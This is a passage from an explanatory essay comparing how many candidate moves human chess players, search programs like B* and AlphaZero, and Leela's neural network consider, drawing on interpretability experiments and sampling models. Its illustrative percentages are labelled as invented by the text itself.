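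Each move has a realistic value, which is the best estimate of its worth, and an optimistic value, which is what it might be worth if everything went well. Suppose the favourite has a realistic value of 0.4 pawns and its only serious rival has an optimistic value of 0.8. The program can't stop yet, because the rival might turn out better. It can try to raise the favourite's realistic value to 0.8, or look for replies that bring the rival's optimistic value down to 0.4. With several serious rivals, it may take less search to prove that the favourite is very good than to refute each rival.

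In one of Berliner and McConnell's examples, White can capture a queen with a pawn, and every other move loses. The program needs to examine just one position, because the capture leaves White about a pawn ahead and no other move could achieve more. It doesn't need to work out whether White will eventually win the game. A standard full-width program would keep searching all the alternatives.

Earlier selective programs went wrong partly because they lacked this kind of comparison. Kozdrowicki's program kept examining the move it rated best when it should have been ruling out the alternatives. Harris's program assigned every move the same initial uncertainty, so it couldn't distinguish the promising ones and wasted much of its search.

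B* also accounts for how many good continuations a move has. Two moves may have the same optimistic value, but if one has three promising continuations and the other has only one, the first is the better choice because some of its continuations can fail without ruining it. The program therefore keeps a probability distribution for each move's value instead of just an upper and a lower limit.

Berliner and McConnell claimed that their program was the best purely selective searcher reported so far, a narrower claim than saying it beat the full-width programs. Its ideas came from shallow searches, which are slower than recognising a pattern. They suspected that human players rely on learned structure instead, which programs could not do until neural networks were available.

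### How AlphaZero divides its effort

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it convincingly beat the conventional program Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. These figures understate AlphaZero's computation, since it runs a large neural network for each position. But the result shows that a very selective search can win if the network suggests good enough moves.

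The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who is winning. The search then consists of many visits. On each visit, the program starts from the position on the board and repeatedly picks the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it hasn't seen before. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average result of every move on the way there. In its basic form, the score is:

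score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability the network gave the move. N is how often the search has reached the position where the choice is made, n is how often it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. The second part of the score favours moves that the network gave a high probability and that the search hasn't tried much. As n grows, that part shrinks and Q counts for more.

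Take the invented position from earlier in which the network gives move A a probability of 50 per cent, B 30 per cent, C 10 per cent and 27 other moves the remaining 10 per cent between them. Let c be 1, and suppose for simplicity that every visit to A returns 0.1, every visit to B returns 0.3 and every visit to C returns −0.1. A move that the program hasn't tried yet has a Q of 0. The first six visits go like this:

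| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.22 | B |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.24 | A |

The program starts with A, the network's favourite, but B gives better results, and the program then switches between the two. After 20 visits, it has tried A seven times, B 12 times and C once. After 100, the counts are about 20, 78 and two. The effective number of candidates, calculated from the shares of visits, falls from 2.9 in the network's original probabilities to 2.1 after 20 visits and 1.5 after 100.

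The search doesn't try any of the other 27 moves until about its 6,700th visit, which AlphaZero would reach in less than a tenth of a second. In a minute, it would make almost five million visits and try every legal move, but B would still get more than 99 per cent of the visits. This search considered 30 moves if we count every move it tried, but only about one if we weight moves by their share of the visits.

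In a real search, the results change as the program looks deeper. If it found a strong reply to B, the average for B would fall and the visits would go back to A. The program needs no separate rule for returning to an abandoned move, because it compares the moves again before every visit.

### What a small budget buys

A searcher with a small budget can't do what either of these programs does. The table shows how many positions a searcher must examine to cover every line if it considers the same number of moves at each position, not counting the starting position.

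| Moves per position | 2 plies | 3 plies | 4 plies | 5 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 |
| 3 | 12 | 39 | 120 | 363 |
| 5 | 30 | 155 | 780 | 3,905 |
| 30 | 930 | 27,930 | 837,930 | 25,137,930 |

With three moves per position, searching three plies means examining 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 positions, and a fourth ply brings the total to 120. A searcher who instead follows three candidates for five plies each, without branching, examines only 15 positions.

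How many positions a wider search adds therefore depends on where the player considers the extra moves. If each candidate at the root is followed by a single five-ply line, going from three candidates to six adds 15 positions. Considering extra moves at every later position as well multiplies the number of positions at each ply. With about 60 positions, roughly what the Swiss masters reached, a player can follow 12 unbranched five-ply lines, but can't search three moves per position even four plies deep.

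The value of an unbranched line depends on how good its moves are. In a five-ply line, the searcher has to guess four moves after the candidate. If each guess is right 90 per cent of the time, all four are right about 66 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per guess, that falls to 24 per cent. A searcher with poor guesses has to use some of its search effort on branches, especially on the opponent's replies, which leaves less for other candidates.

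### How many options should a limited searcher sample?

*Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) works out the best way to divide a fixed number of samples, called the searcher's capacity, among many options in a simple case. Each option has an unknown chance of success, and each sample shows one success or failure. The searcher knows how these chances are distributed overall but can't initially tell the options apart. It must decide how many samples to give each option before it sees any results, and then it picks the option that looks best.

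If all chances of success are equally common, and the searcher gives L samples to each of M options, the option it picks has an average chance of success of:

1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L + 1)^M] / [(L + 1)^M × (L + 2)]

For a capacity of 100, the formula gives these results:

| Options sampled | Samples for each | Average chance of success of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.82 |
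| 10 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |

A searcher that samples only one option learns a lot about it but has nothing to compare it with. One that samples all 100 will find about 50 successes and have no way to choose between them. Sampling ten options works best, but sampling 20 is almost as good, and sampling five is only about 6 per cent worse.

A searcher that can take five samples or fewer does best to use each one on a different option. Above five, the best number of options grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so a searcher with 100 times as many samples should consider only about ten times as many options.

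The best number also depends on how common good options are. When most options are good, the searcher should consider fewer and sample each one more, because it needs to tell the excellent ones from the merely good. With a capacity of 20, it should sample only about five options. When most options are bad, the main problem is finding a good one at all, so with the same capacity it should sample about ten, none of them more than three times.

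Moreno-Bote and colleagues also consider a searcher that can use early results to decide where to sample next. It does best to start with more options than it would without feedback, then give later samples only to those that are doing well. AlphaZero's visits and de Groot's progressive deepening partly follow this pattern. The gain is modest, though, since a searcher that follows the square-root rule and ignores the feedback does less than 9 per cent worse.

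People seem to adjust their sampling roughly correctly in laboratory versions of this problem, according to *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*.

### Is five a special number?

*Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2022) presents a later version of the model that replaces the separate samples with time, which the searcher can divide as finely as it likes. When the searcher has little time, or the options are hard to tell apart, the best number of options to consider is exactly five, however their values are distributed. This is close to the counts from chess, where De Groot's players averaged 4.5.

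The match is probably a coincidence. In the model, the benefit of sampling M options under these conditions is proportional to the average highest value among M random draws from a bell curve, divided by the square root of M. More options mean a better highest draw, but each option gets less time. The result is 0.489 for three options, 0.515 for four, 0.520 for five, 0.517 for six and 0.487 for ten. Five is only slightly better than four or six, and considering three or ten would lose only about 6 per cent of the benefit. Differences this small wouldn't keep players close to five.

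In the model, the searcher also knows nothing about the options in advance, but a chess player can dismiss most legal moves on sight. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote say that prior information would reduce the number of options worth considering.

### Why a different model recommends two

Chess moves lead to further choices, so a model with a tree might be a better guide. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2022) studies an endless tree in which every position has its own reward, good or bad, with an average of zero. Sampling a position reveals its reward. Again, the searcher has to place all its samples before seeing any results. It then takes the path with the highest total reward.

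Suppose a search can sample six moves, each equally likely to earn a reward of +1 or −1. If it samples six first moves, it will almost certainly find a good one, for an expected total of 0.97. If it samples two first moves and two continuations of each, its expected total rises to 1.19, because it can find two good rewards in a row. If it samples a single line of six moves, its expected total is zero, because it has no alternatives to choose from.

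Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that searching two branches at each step worked best under most of the conditions they tried. When the number of branches could vary with depth, it was usually best to choose two moves at the start and follow each without branching. Wider searches were better mainly when the probability of a good reward was below 10 per cent or when there were fewer than ten samples.

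This result is weaker support for narrow, human-style search than it appears, because several of the model's assumptions favour depth. In the model, a longer path collects more rewards, whereas in chess the result of a line depends on where it ends. When Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote made distant rewards count for much less, wide search became better. The model's tree also has no opponent, and a chess player who follows one attractive line but leaves out the opponent's best reply may learn nothing useful about the move. The model gives a good reason not to spread a search budget too thinly, but its answer of two shouldn't be applied to chess.

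### When is another candidate worth adding?

In both models, all the options look alike at the start. A chess searcher, however, uses memory, a set of rules or a neural network to propose moves in order, and the value of considering another candidate depends heavily on how good that order is.

Suppose one proposer puts the best move first 70 per cent of the time and a weaker one does so 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a searcher with only one candidate always plays it, and that each extra candidate takes four percentage points off the chance that the searcher will choose the best move when it is on the list, because the searcher has less time for each move and more chances to be misled. The table shows the chance that the best move is on the list multiplied by the chance that the searcher then chooses it.

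| Candidates | Better proposer: best move listed | Better proposer: best move played | Weaker proposer: best move listed | Weaker proposer: best move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70.0% | 30% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 85% | 81.6% | 50% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 92% | 84.6% | 64% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 96% | 84.5% | 74% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 98% | 82.3% | 82% | 68.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 79.2% | 88% | 70.4% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 75.6% | 92% | 69.9% |

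The searcher should consider three candidates with the better proposer and six with the weaker one. If a proposer put the best move first 97 per cent of the time, the searcher should play the first suggestion, because with two candidates it would choose the best move only 96 per cent of the time, even if that move were always one of the two.

These percentages are invented, and a different penalty for extra candidates would change the best numbers of candidates. If the penalty were only one point, for example, the searcher with the better proposer should consider five candidates instead of three. The example also treats every move except the best as a failure, so it exaggerates the need for extra candidates when several moves are about equally good.

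A short list of candidate moves can make sense because the proposer is strong or because the search budget is small. The early selective programs used short lists, but their proposers weren't good enough. They were roughly like weak players who consider few moves because they can think of only a few.

### The cost of switching

The budget tables assume that the searcher can switch lines in no time. That is nearly true for a program, which can take back a move on its internal board almost instantly. An AlphaZero-style program also keeps its whole tree in memory, so it can return to any candidate without re-evaluating positions.

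A human player has to rebuild the position in his head each time he switches lines. If he can examine 60 positions and follows each line for five plies, he can look at 12 lines when switching takes no effort, but only seven when each switch takes as much effort as examining three positions.

If switching between moves takes a lot of effort, a player doesn't necessarily need to consider fewer of them. He can examine four candidates in four visits, or make ten visits by going back and forth between two. Most of the extra effort comes from returning to moves he has already examined, so he should make fewer and longer visits. He should consider fewer candidates only when even a first look takes a lot of effort, or when he can't remember the result of one move while he examines the next.

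A searcher with more capacity should usually use some of it to consider more candidates, but the number of candidates should grow much more slowly than the capacity. With better suggestions of which moves to consider, a searcher needs fewer candidates, sometimes only one. Two equally strong searchers may therefore need quite different numbers of candidates if one has a lot of capacity and poor suggestions and the other has little capacity and good suggestions.

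## What alternatives have been found inside chess networks?

Experiments on Leela's policy network give good evidence that it works out one line of future moves in some positions, and weaker evidence that it sometimes works out two. The experiments didn't measure how many lines the network considers, because the researchers chose positions that had one or two lines to look for. Move probabilities read from the middle of the network are often spread over three or more moves, but the network can give a move a high probability without analyzing it.

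### One line

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves but a smaller, weaker network doesn't, because these are the most likely to need look-ahead.

The main technique is activation patching. The researchers make a small change to a position, such as removing a pawn, that spoils the winning move but hardly affects what the weaker network plays. They run Leela's network on both positions, then run it on the original again, this time overwriting one square's row of numbers at one layer with the row from the altered position. If the winning move's probability falls, the overwritten row held information the network was using.

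In the puzzle that White wins with a knight move to g6, the altered square matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers. The early and late results are expected, because the alteration enters the network at the altered square, and the network scores the knight move partly from the row for g6. But h4 is where the rook gives mate two plies after the knight move.

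The same thing happened across the whole set. At layer 10, overwriting the landing square of the player's follow-up move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Overwriting the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, was equivalent to cutting it from 50 to about 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that seems to carry this information back to the first move. An attention head copies information between squares, and this one has 4,096 weights, one for each pairing of a sending and a receiving square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing the single weight from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square did at least as much damage as a cut from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a probe, a small separate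 model that reads information from the network's numbers, and it predicted the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but they don't show how many candidates the network considers. It could be following only the winning line, or ten others as well. Every puzzle has a single best line, and the probe outputs one follow-up move per position, whatever else the network may represent. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that the network fails because they wouldn't have known which line to test, even if the network was looking ahead along some other line.

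The patching results could even obscure a rival line, because they show only how far the winning move's odds fall. Overwriting a square that supports a rival move might raise those odds instead.

The network stores information about the follow-up in the row for the square where the first move lands. It could therefore handle several lines at once, since two candidate moves that land on different squares could each have their own follow-up stored in the same layer.

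### Two lines

Cruz tested for a second line by searching about four million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. After either move, it had to give both the opponent's reply and the follow-up a probability of at least 70 per cent. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, without ending in checkmate, and the first moves and follow-ups had to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles met all these conditions.

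The number two is therefore a condition of the experiment, and that condition doesn't rule out a third candidate. A position could pass with the probability split 70 to 30 between two moves, which gives an effective number of 1.7. It could also pass with 30 per cent on each of the two leading moves and the rest spread thinly over 28 others, which gives more than five. Cruz didn't look for follow-ups to any moves beyond the leading two.

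Here, line A is the solution and line B is the alternative. Cruz altered each position in a way that harmed both lines, then overwrote one square at a time. Overwriting the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and overwriting A's landing square did the same for B. This alone is little evidence of look-ahead, because overwriting B's square lowers B's score directly and the move probabilities must add up to one.

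The follow-up squares are more informative. Overwriting the landing square of B's follow-up often raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. B's first move neither starts nor lands on that square, so the move's score doesn't depend directly on the square. Some information stored there must have counted in B's favour.

These effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line. Cruz attributes this largely to the divided probability, and says that the two first moves also had noticeably unequal probabilities in half to two-thirds of the puzzles. The effects also varied with the pattern of landing squares. Cruz shows results for four patterns, with 36 to 111 puzzles each and 267 in all. The effects were clearest in the patterns where the layer-12 head is most active, typically those in which the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed. Jenner and colleagues had found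 a similar difference for single lines. The opponent replies on that square in 83 per cent of their selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection.

The layer-12 head carried information from the follow-up to the first move within each of the two lines, but little from one line to the other. The network may therefore score each line separately and compare them only minimally, when it converts all the scores into probabilities.

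Each head belongs to a single layer, so if one head does this for both lines, the network would be considering two moves at once. But the results are averages over many puzzles, and a network that followed only A in some puzzles and only B in others could produce much the same averages.

A few positions that Cruz constructed by hand are better evidence on this point because each can be examined on its own. In one, two first moves force checkmate. The network favoured rook moves instead, but the head still mainly connected the squares of the two mating lines, though weakly. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves, the network favoured the mates and the connections became much stronger. In the changed position, the head also linked the follow-up of one line to the first move of the other, so it didn't keep the lines fully separate.

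Cruz also examined ten puzzles in which the same first move allows two different mating follow-ups. In the clearest puzzle, both follow-ups supported the first move, although the head contributed fairly little. Because both lines begin with the same move, this example involves only one candidate move.

Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, a square might matter because an undefended piece is on it now, rather than because the network has calculated a capture there two plies later. The experiments therefore provide evidence for at least two lines in some carefully selected positions, but they don't establish a maximum.

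### Reading the moves at each layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses a method that doesn't require choosing the lines in advance. To read the moves at a given layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping only the steps that rescale the numbers. They then pass the 64 rows through the network's usual final stage, which gives a probability for every legal move at the input and at each layer.

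In one of the positions, Black has 32 legal moves and wins by giving check with a bishop on h2. White takes the bishop, and Black's rook then wins material on c6. The main alternatives are a rook capture on e3 and a quieter rook move to e5. The paper numbers the layers from 0, so layer 7 is the eighth of the 15.

At layer 7, the rook move to e5 has 48.65 per cent of the probability, the capture 30.72 per cent and the bishop check 16.54 per cent. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.3584, and dividing one by that sum gives an effective number of 2.79 candidates. At the output, the bishop check has 92.87 per cent, and the same calculation gives 1.16. Including the rest of the 32 moves changes neither result at two decimal places.

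The table gives the probabilities of four moves, in per cent, at selected layers. The effective numbers include all 32 moves.

| Layer | Bishop check on h2 (wins) | Rook takes on e3 | Rook to e5 | Pawn to a4 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.1 | 15.4 | 0.5 | 57.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 86.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 16.5 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 38.8 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
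| 11 | 23.2 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 51.2 | 5.7 | 35.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 13 | 67.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Output | 92.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The middle layers look rather like a player choosing between three candidate moves. But at layer 3, nearly all the probability is on a single wrong move, so the number of candidates doesn't fall steadily, as it might if the network began with all the legal moves and eliminated the bad ones.

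Other positions give quite different numbers. The paper prints full tables for six puzzles that the network solves. Across these puzzles, the effective number ranges from 2.2 to 7.1 at layer 7 and from 1.2 to 2.7 at the output. The puzzle with the knight move to g6 has the highest number at layer 7, and its number reaches nearly 12 at layer 9 before falling to 2.0 at the output. The six puzzles are illustrations, so their average wouldn't mean much.

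The researchers also measured the entropy of the move probabilities in 10,000 positions from computer games. Entropy is a related quantity that is higher when more moves share the probability. Its median changed only slightly from layer to layer, even though the ranking of the moves changed a great deal. The network therefore does not generally arrive at a move by narrowing three moves to one, as it does in the table.

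### Probability without analysis

The first row of the table shows a spread of probability that doesn't come from search. The effective number is 2.8 at both the input and layer 7, but at the input no information has yet passed between squares, so the network can't have computed the consequences of any move.

A move can also gain probability later on because it fits a rule of thumb. The capture on e3 has a probability of 87 per cent at layer 3, probably just because it wins material immediately. In another of the six puzzles, a queen check on g1 has 49 per cent at layer 9 and 47 per cent at layer 10, although it loses the queen. The researchers suggest that the network has learned to treat queen checks as important. If the network had looked even as far as the opponent's best reply, it should have rejected this check.

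The middle layers' top moves are also generally not very good. The researchers held a tournament in which each layer always played its top move. Layer 7 was rated 1028, so its three moves in the worked example are, in effect, a weak player's choices. The full network was rated 2268, and most of the difference came from the last few layers.

The readout can also miss analysis in progress. It shows what the final stage would produce from a layer's numbers if the network stopped there, but later layers may use information that the final stage can't read. At layer 10 in the knight puzzle, for instance, information about the rook's mating square had not yet been passed to the first move.

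To show that a network is analysing a candidate move, researchers need to find information inside the network about where the move leads, then show that changing that information affects the move's probability. Jenner and colleagues did this for one line, and Cruz attempted it for two. We have only probabilities for the three moves at layer 7.

### Analysis without a high probability

Conversely, a network can rank the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not at the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calls these positions forgotten puzzles. In its main example, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. The network gives the capture a probability of 88 per cent at layer 12, 31 per cent at layer 13 and 6 per cent at the output, where three quiet moves rank higher. The effective number of candidates rises from 1.3 to 4.5 because the network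 shifts most of its probability to losing moves.

The queen capture might rank first at an intermediate layer without the network having calculated the mate. It already leads at layer 0 with 46 per cent, perhaps only because it is a capture that gives check. The researchers therefore collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them. They found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe decoded the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In the queen example, removing the one weight in the layer-12 head cut the capture's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

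A network can therefore analyse a move even if it gives that move a probability of only 6 per cent. Counting only the moves above 10 per cent at the output would include three losing moves and leave out the move whose consequences the network had demonstrably examined.

Look-ahead may not have been what ranked the correct move first in every forgotten puzzle. In cases where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-last layer, removing the weight displaced that move 30 per cent of the time. In the rest, other parts of the network may have carried the same information, or the move may have ranked first for some other reason.

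In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers found that late layers increasingly favour moves that keep the king safe and limit the opponent's threats, which may explain why the network drops the solutions. When they adjusted the numbers at layer 13 to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

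This is good evidence that caution matters, but weaker evidence that the adjustment restores lines the network had already calculated. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment also solved 34 per cent of those in which the correct move had not ranked first at any layer. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a less cautious network should solve more of them even if it calculates nothing extra.

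The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. In these puzzles, the tree search that supplies the network's training targets gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average. The researchers think the network learned a preference for safety that usually works and applied it to unusual positions where it fails.

The network also has a second output that estimates who is winning. In the queen example, it gives Black a 96 per cent chance of losing in the original position. Given the position after the queen capture as a new input, it gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning. Across the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's own choice 97 per cent of the time. A simple program that tried every legal move once and compared these estimates would therefore avoid nearly all of these mistakes. This means that any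 comparison within a single forward pass isn't a reliable one-ply search of all the legal moves.

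## Do the human numbers carry over to networks?

The human numbers carry over only in part. The human studies show that a good searcher can manage with few candidate moves, so finding few inside a network doesn't rule out search. But they don't show that a searching network should hold three to five moves at once, because the human figure is a total for many minutes of thought, and a forward pass has different strengths and limits.

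### The argument in steps

The reasoning from players to networks goes like this:

1. Strong chess players search when they choose a move.
2. They examine only a few candidate moves while they search.
3. Good search therefore doesn't require many candidates.
4. A searching network is enough like a strong player for the human numbers to apply to it.

The first three steps support the conclusion that a network with few candidates may still be searching. People who add the fourth step usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that a competent searching network will show three to five candidates at once.

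The human numbers support the modest conclusion that good search doesn't require many candidate moves. De Groot's players averaged fewer than five moves, and Campitelli's international master solved a very hard problem by examining one. The conclusion holds however closely a network resembles a person, because a requirement of good search would apply to people too. There is also evidence from programs, since an AlphaZero-style program can give nearly all its visits to one or two moves.

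It does get weaker as the number of candidates approaches one. The international master compared many lines, but they all began with the same move. If researchers never found more than one candidate in a network, at any layer or in any position, the network could still be looking ahead, and even comparing continuations of that one move. But it wouldn't be choosing between candidate moves by comparing where they lead.

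The strong conclusion has more serious problems. Players mostly calculate one candidate at a time, so the human evidence suggests that they consider about one move at once, with some memory of the others. The total number of moves they examine also varies widely, from one to 13 among Campitelli's four players. A network may also have a different search budget and better or worse first suggestions, so its best number of candidates may differ.

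### Which part of human thinking is a forward pass like?

To apply a human count to a network, we have to decide which part of a player's thinking a forward pass corresponds to. We can't decide by clock time, because a pass takes a fraction of a second whatever the network computes. The table shows what we would expect under each possible match. All three expectations are inferred from the human studies, and nobody has measured any of them in a network.

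| What the network's work resembles | What to expect |
|---|---|
| A player's first seconds | One to three moves, mostly recognised and not calculated |
| A whole deliberation, with layers in place of minutes | Three to five moves across all the layers, perhaps one under analysis at a time |
| A deliberation that can continue, as in a recurrent network or a tree search | Repeated returns to the same moves over time |

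Players search very little in the first five seconds, according to reports Gobet cites from people who saw a position for that long and then described their thoughts. He also estimates that people can work through perhaps eight positions a minute. That is one every seven and a half seconds, so five seconds wouldn't be enough for even one. The moves players think of this early must come mostly from recognition.

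If a forward pass is like a player's first seconds, the first row's figure of one to three moves is a reasonable guess for the network. But the same comparison suggests that the network hardly searches at all, because players do most of their searching in the next ten minutes. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate how many moves a network considers if it does search.

The second row also fits poorly. A player who has finished with one candidate move can use the same skills on the next, but each layer of a network has its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. To calculate one move in layer 5 and another in layer 10, the network would have to learn much the same calculation twice. Within a layer, however, the network applies the same weights to all 64 squares, so two candidate moves that land on different squares can go through the same step together without extra computation.

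The timing in Leela's network supports the same conclusion. The attention head that carries information about a follow-up move back to the first move is in layer 12, counting from 0, so only two layers remain after it. This gives the network little opportunity to finish with one candidate, turn to another and then come back. The Swiss masters, by contrast, returned to earlier moves about six times per position. If a forward pass compares candidates, it probably works on them at the same time.

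### Networks that can return to a plan

The third row applies to networks that run repeatedly before they act. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each step, keeping its internal state from one run to the next.

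Bush and colleagues trained a simple probe to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions map the agent's plan. In one example, the network first plans a short route that turns out not to work, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it switches a box's planned target. The researchers could steer the agent by altering the plans inside the network.

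This resembles a player who abandons a line and tries another, and it is better evidence of planning than any count of candidates. But we can learn little from it about how many candidates the network considers. The network does extend several parts of its plan at once, but these parts can concern different boxes, all of which have to be moved, so they need not be alternatives in the way two chess moves are. The probe also gives only one direction for each square, so it couldn't have detected the network comparing two pushes of the same box from the same place.

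Leela's full engine returns to moves more obviously, because its tree search visits them repeatedly. Researchers can read these visits from the program's records without using probes, but they should keep this count separate from anything they find inside the network. If the engine evaluates only one position, it plays the move the network ranks highest. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that with enough search, the engine recovers solutions that the network alone had dropped.

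### Differences that raise or lower the number

People calculate one line at a time partly because their short-term memory is small and they must rebuild the position in their heads each time they switch lines. A forward pass has neither problem, because the network keeps information about every square throughout and could in principle work on ten candidates, or all 30, at the same time. This is a good reason to think the human figures could be too low for a network.

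Leela's training may also encourage the network to consider several moves. It rewards the network for matching the share of visits that a tree search gave each move. If the search gave 60 per cent of its visits to one move and 30 per cent to another, the network does better if it also evaluates the second move accurately, even though only one of them can be played.

On the other hand, a network trained on a huge number of games may recognise the best move more reliably than a person does, and so have less need to consider alternatives. The network may also be unable to keep the follow-ups to two candidate moves separate if both moves land on the same square, because they share a single row of numbers.

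The fixed number of layers doesn't necessarily make the network's lines shorter than a person's. Cruz found that information about the player's own moves three, five and seven plies ahead affects the first move, although the effect is faint at seven. The Swiss masters averaged five plies. The same head in layer 12 can pass information from any of these later moves straight to the first one, so a longer line doesn't necessarily take more layers. But the network can't take longer over a hard position. A player who is unsure can look for another candidate or recheck an old one, whereas the network stops after 15 layers.

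A forward pass seems better suited to working on several moves at once than to returning to the same ones, so a network that searches probably analyzes more candidates at once than a person does. This is no particular reason to expect three to five candidates rather than two or 12.

### Why a count proves little

Finding three or four candidate moves inside a network would match the human figures, but it would be weak evidence that the network searches. Gobet noted that theories of pure pattern recognition also predict few candidates for strong players, and a network that had only learned which moves tend to be good would favour a few too.

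*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies another of Leela's networks and includes a position where White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture that gives check and 26.1 per cent for a different queen capture. The effective number of candidates is about 3.5, close to the Swiss masters' average of 3.2. But a searcher that looked just one ply ahead and recognised the checkmate would put nearly all its probability on that move.

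Lin and colleagues traced the hesitation to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations about White's pawn on g2. So in this case, the human-looking spread over three moves comes largely from a misjudgement.

They also traced which internal features affected each move's probability, and found that the pathways for different candidates were highly parallel. This supports the idea that a network handles several moves side by side, but it doesn't show that the network looks ahead along each of them. They note that the result is consistent with the design of the network's final stage, which scores every move from its own pair of squares. With that design, a network that relied entirely on patterns could also have separate pathways.

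The invented percentages below show roughly how little we learn from counting candidate moves. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a network is as likely to compare lines as to only recognise good moves. She then measures the effective number of candidates in its middle layers.

| Effective number found | Chance if the network compares lines | Chance if it only recognises moves | Chance that it compares lines, after this result |
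|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 25% | 35% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Above 5 | 15% | 15% | 50% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. With equal starting chances, it is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two, so the middle row is 60 / (60 + 50), or 55 per cent. A result in the human range therefore raises the researcher's estimate from 50 to 55 per cent, and even a result below two lowers it only to 42.

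Now suppose she finds between two and five candidates, and then runs a second experiment. She changes the information in the network about where the second-best move leads, and checks whether that move's score changes as it should. Say this happens half the time in networks that compare lines and 5 per cent of the time in networks that only recognise moves. If she gets a positive result, the chance that the network compares lines rises to 92 per cent:

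(0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.92

This assumes that the two results are independent once we know which kind of network it is. A negative result would lower the chance to 39 per cent, which would be useful but far from decisive.

The value of the second experiment depends heavily on the 5 per cent false-positive rate. If pattern recognition could produce the same positive result a quarter of the time, the chance would rise only to 71 per cent.

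### What would be better evidence?

Bush and colleagues give three conditions for saying that a network plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act differently because of them. None of these conditions specifies how many alternatives the network must consider. To show that a chess network compares candidates, researchers would need to find that all three conditions hold for at least two moves in the same position.

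To count as considering the second move, the network must contain information about what happens after it, such as the follow-up that makes it good, and not just assign it a probability. When researchers alter that information so that the follow-up no longer works, the move's score should fall. If they alter it in the opposite way, the score should rise, and sometimes the network should change its choice.

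Measuring each move's raw score as well as its probability helps, because lowering one move's score automatically raises the probabilities of the others. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the change in a single move's raw score, which doesn't depend on the other moves. If the second move's raw score falls while the favourite's stays the same, the network is scoring the two separately and comparing them only at the end. That would still count as a comparison, like the one in Shannon's small tree.

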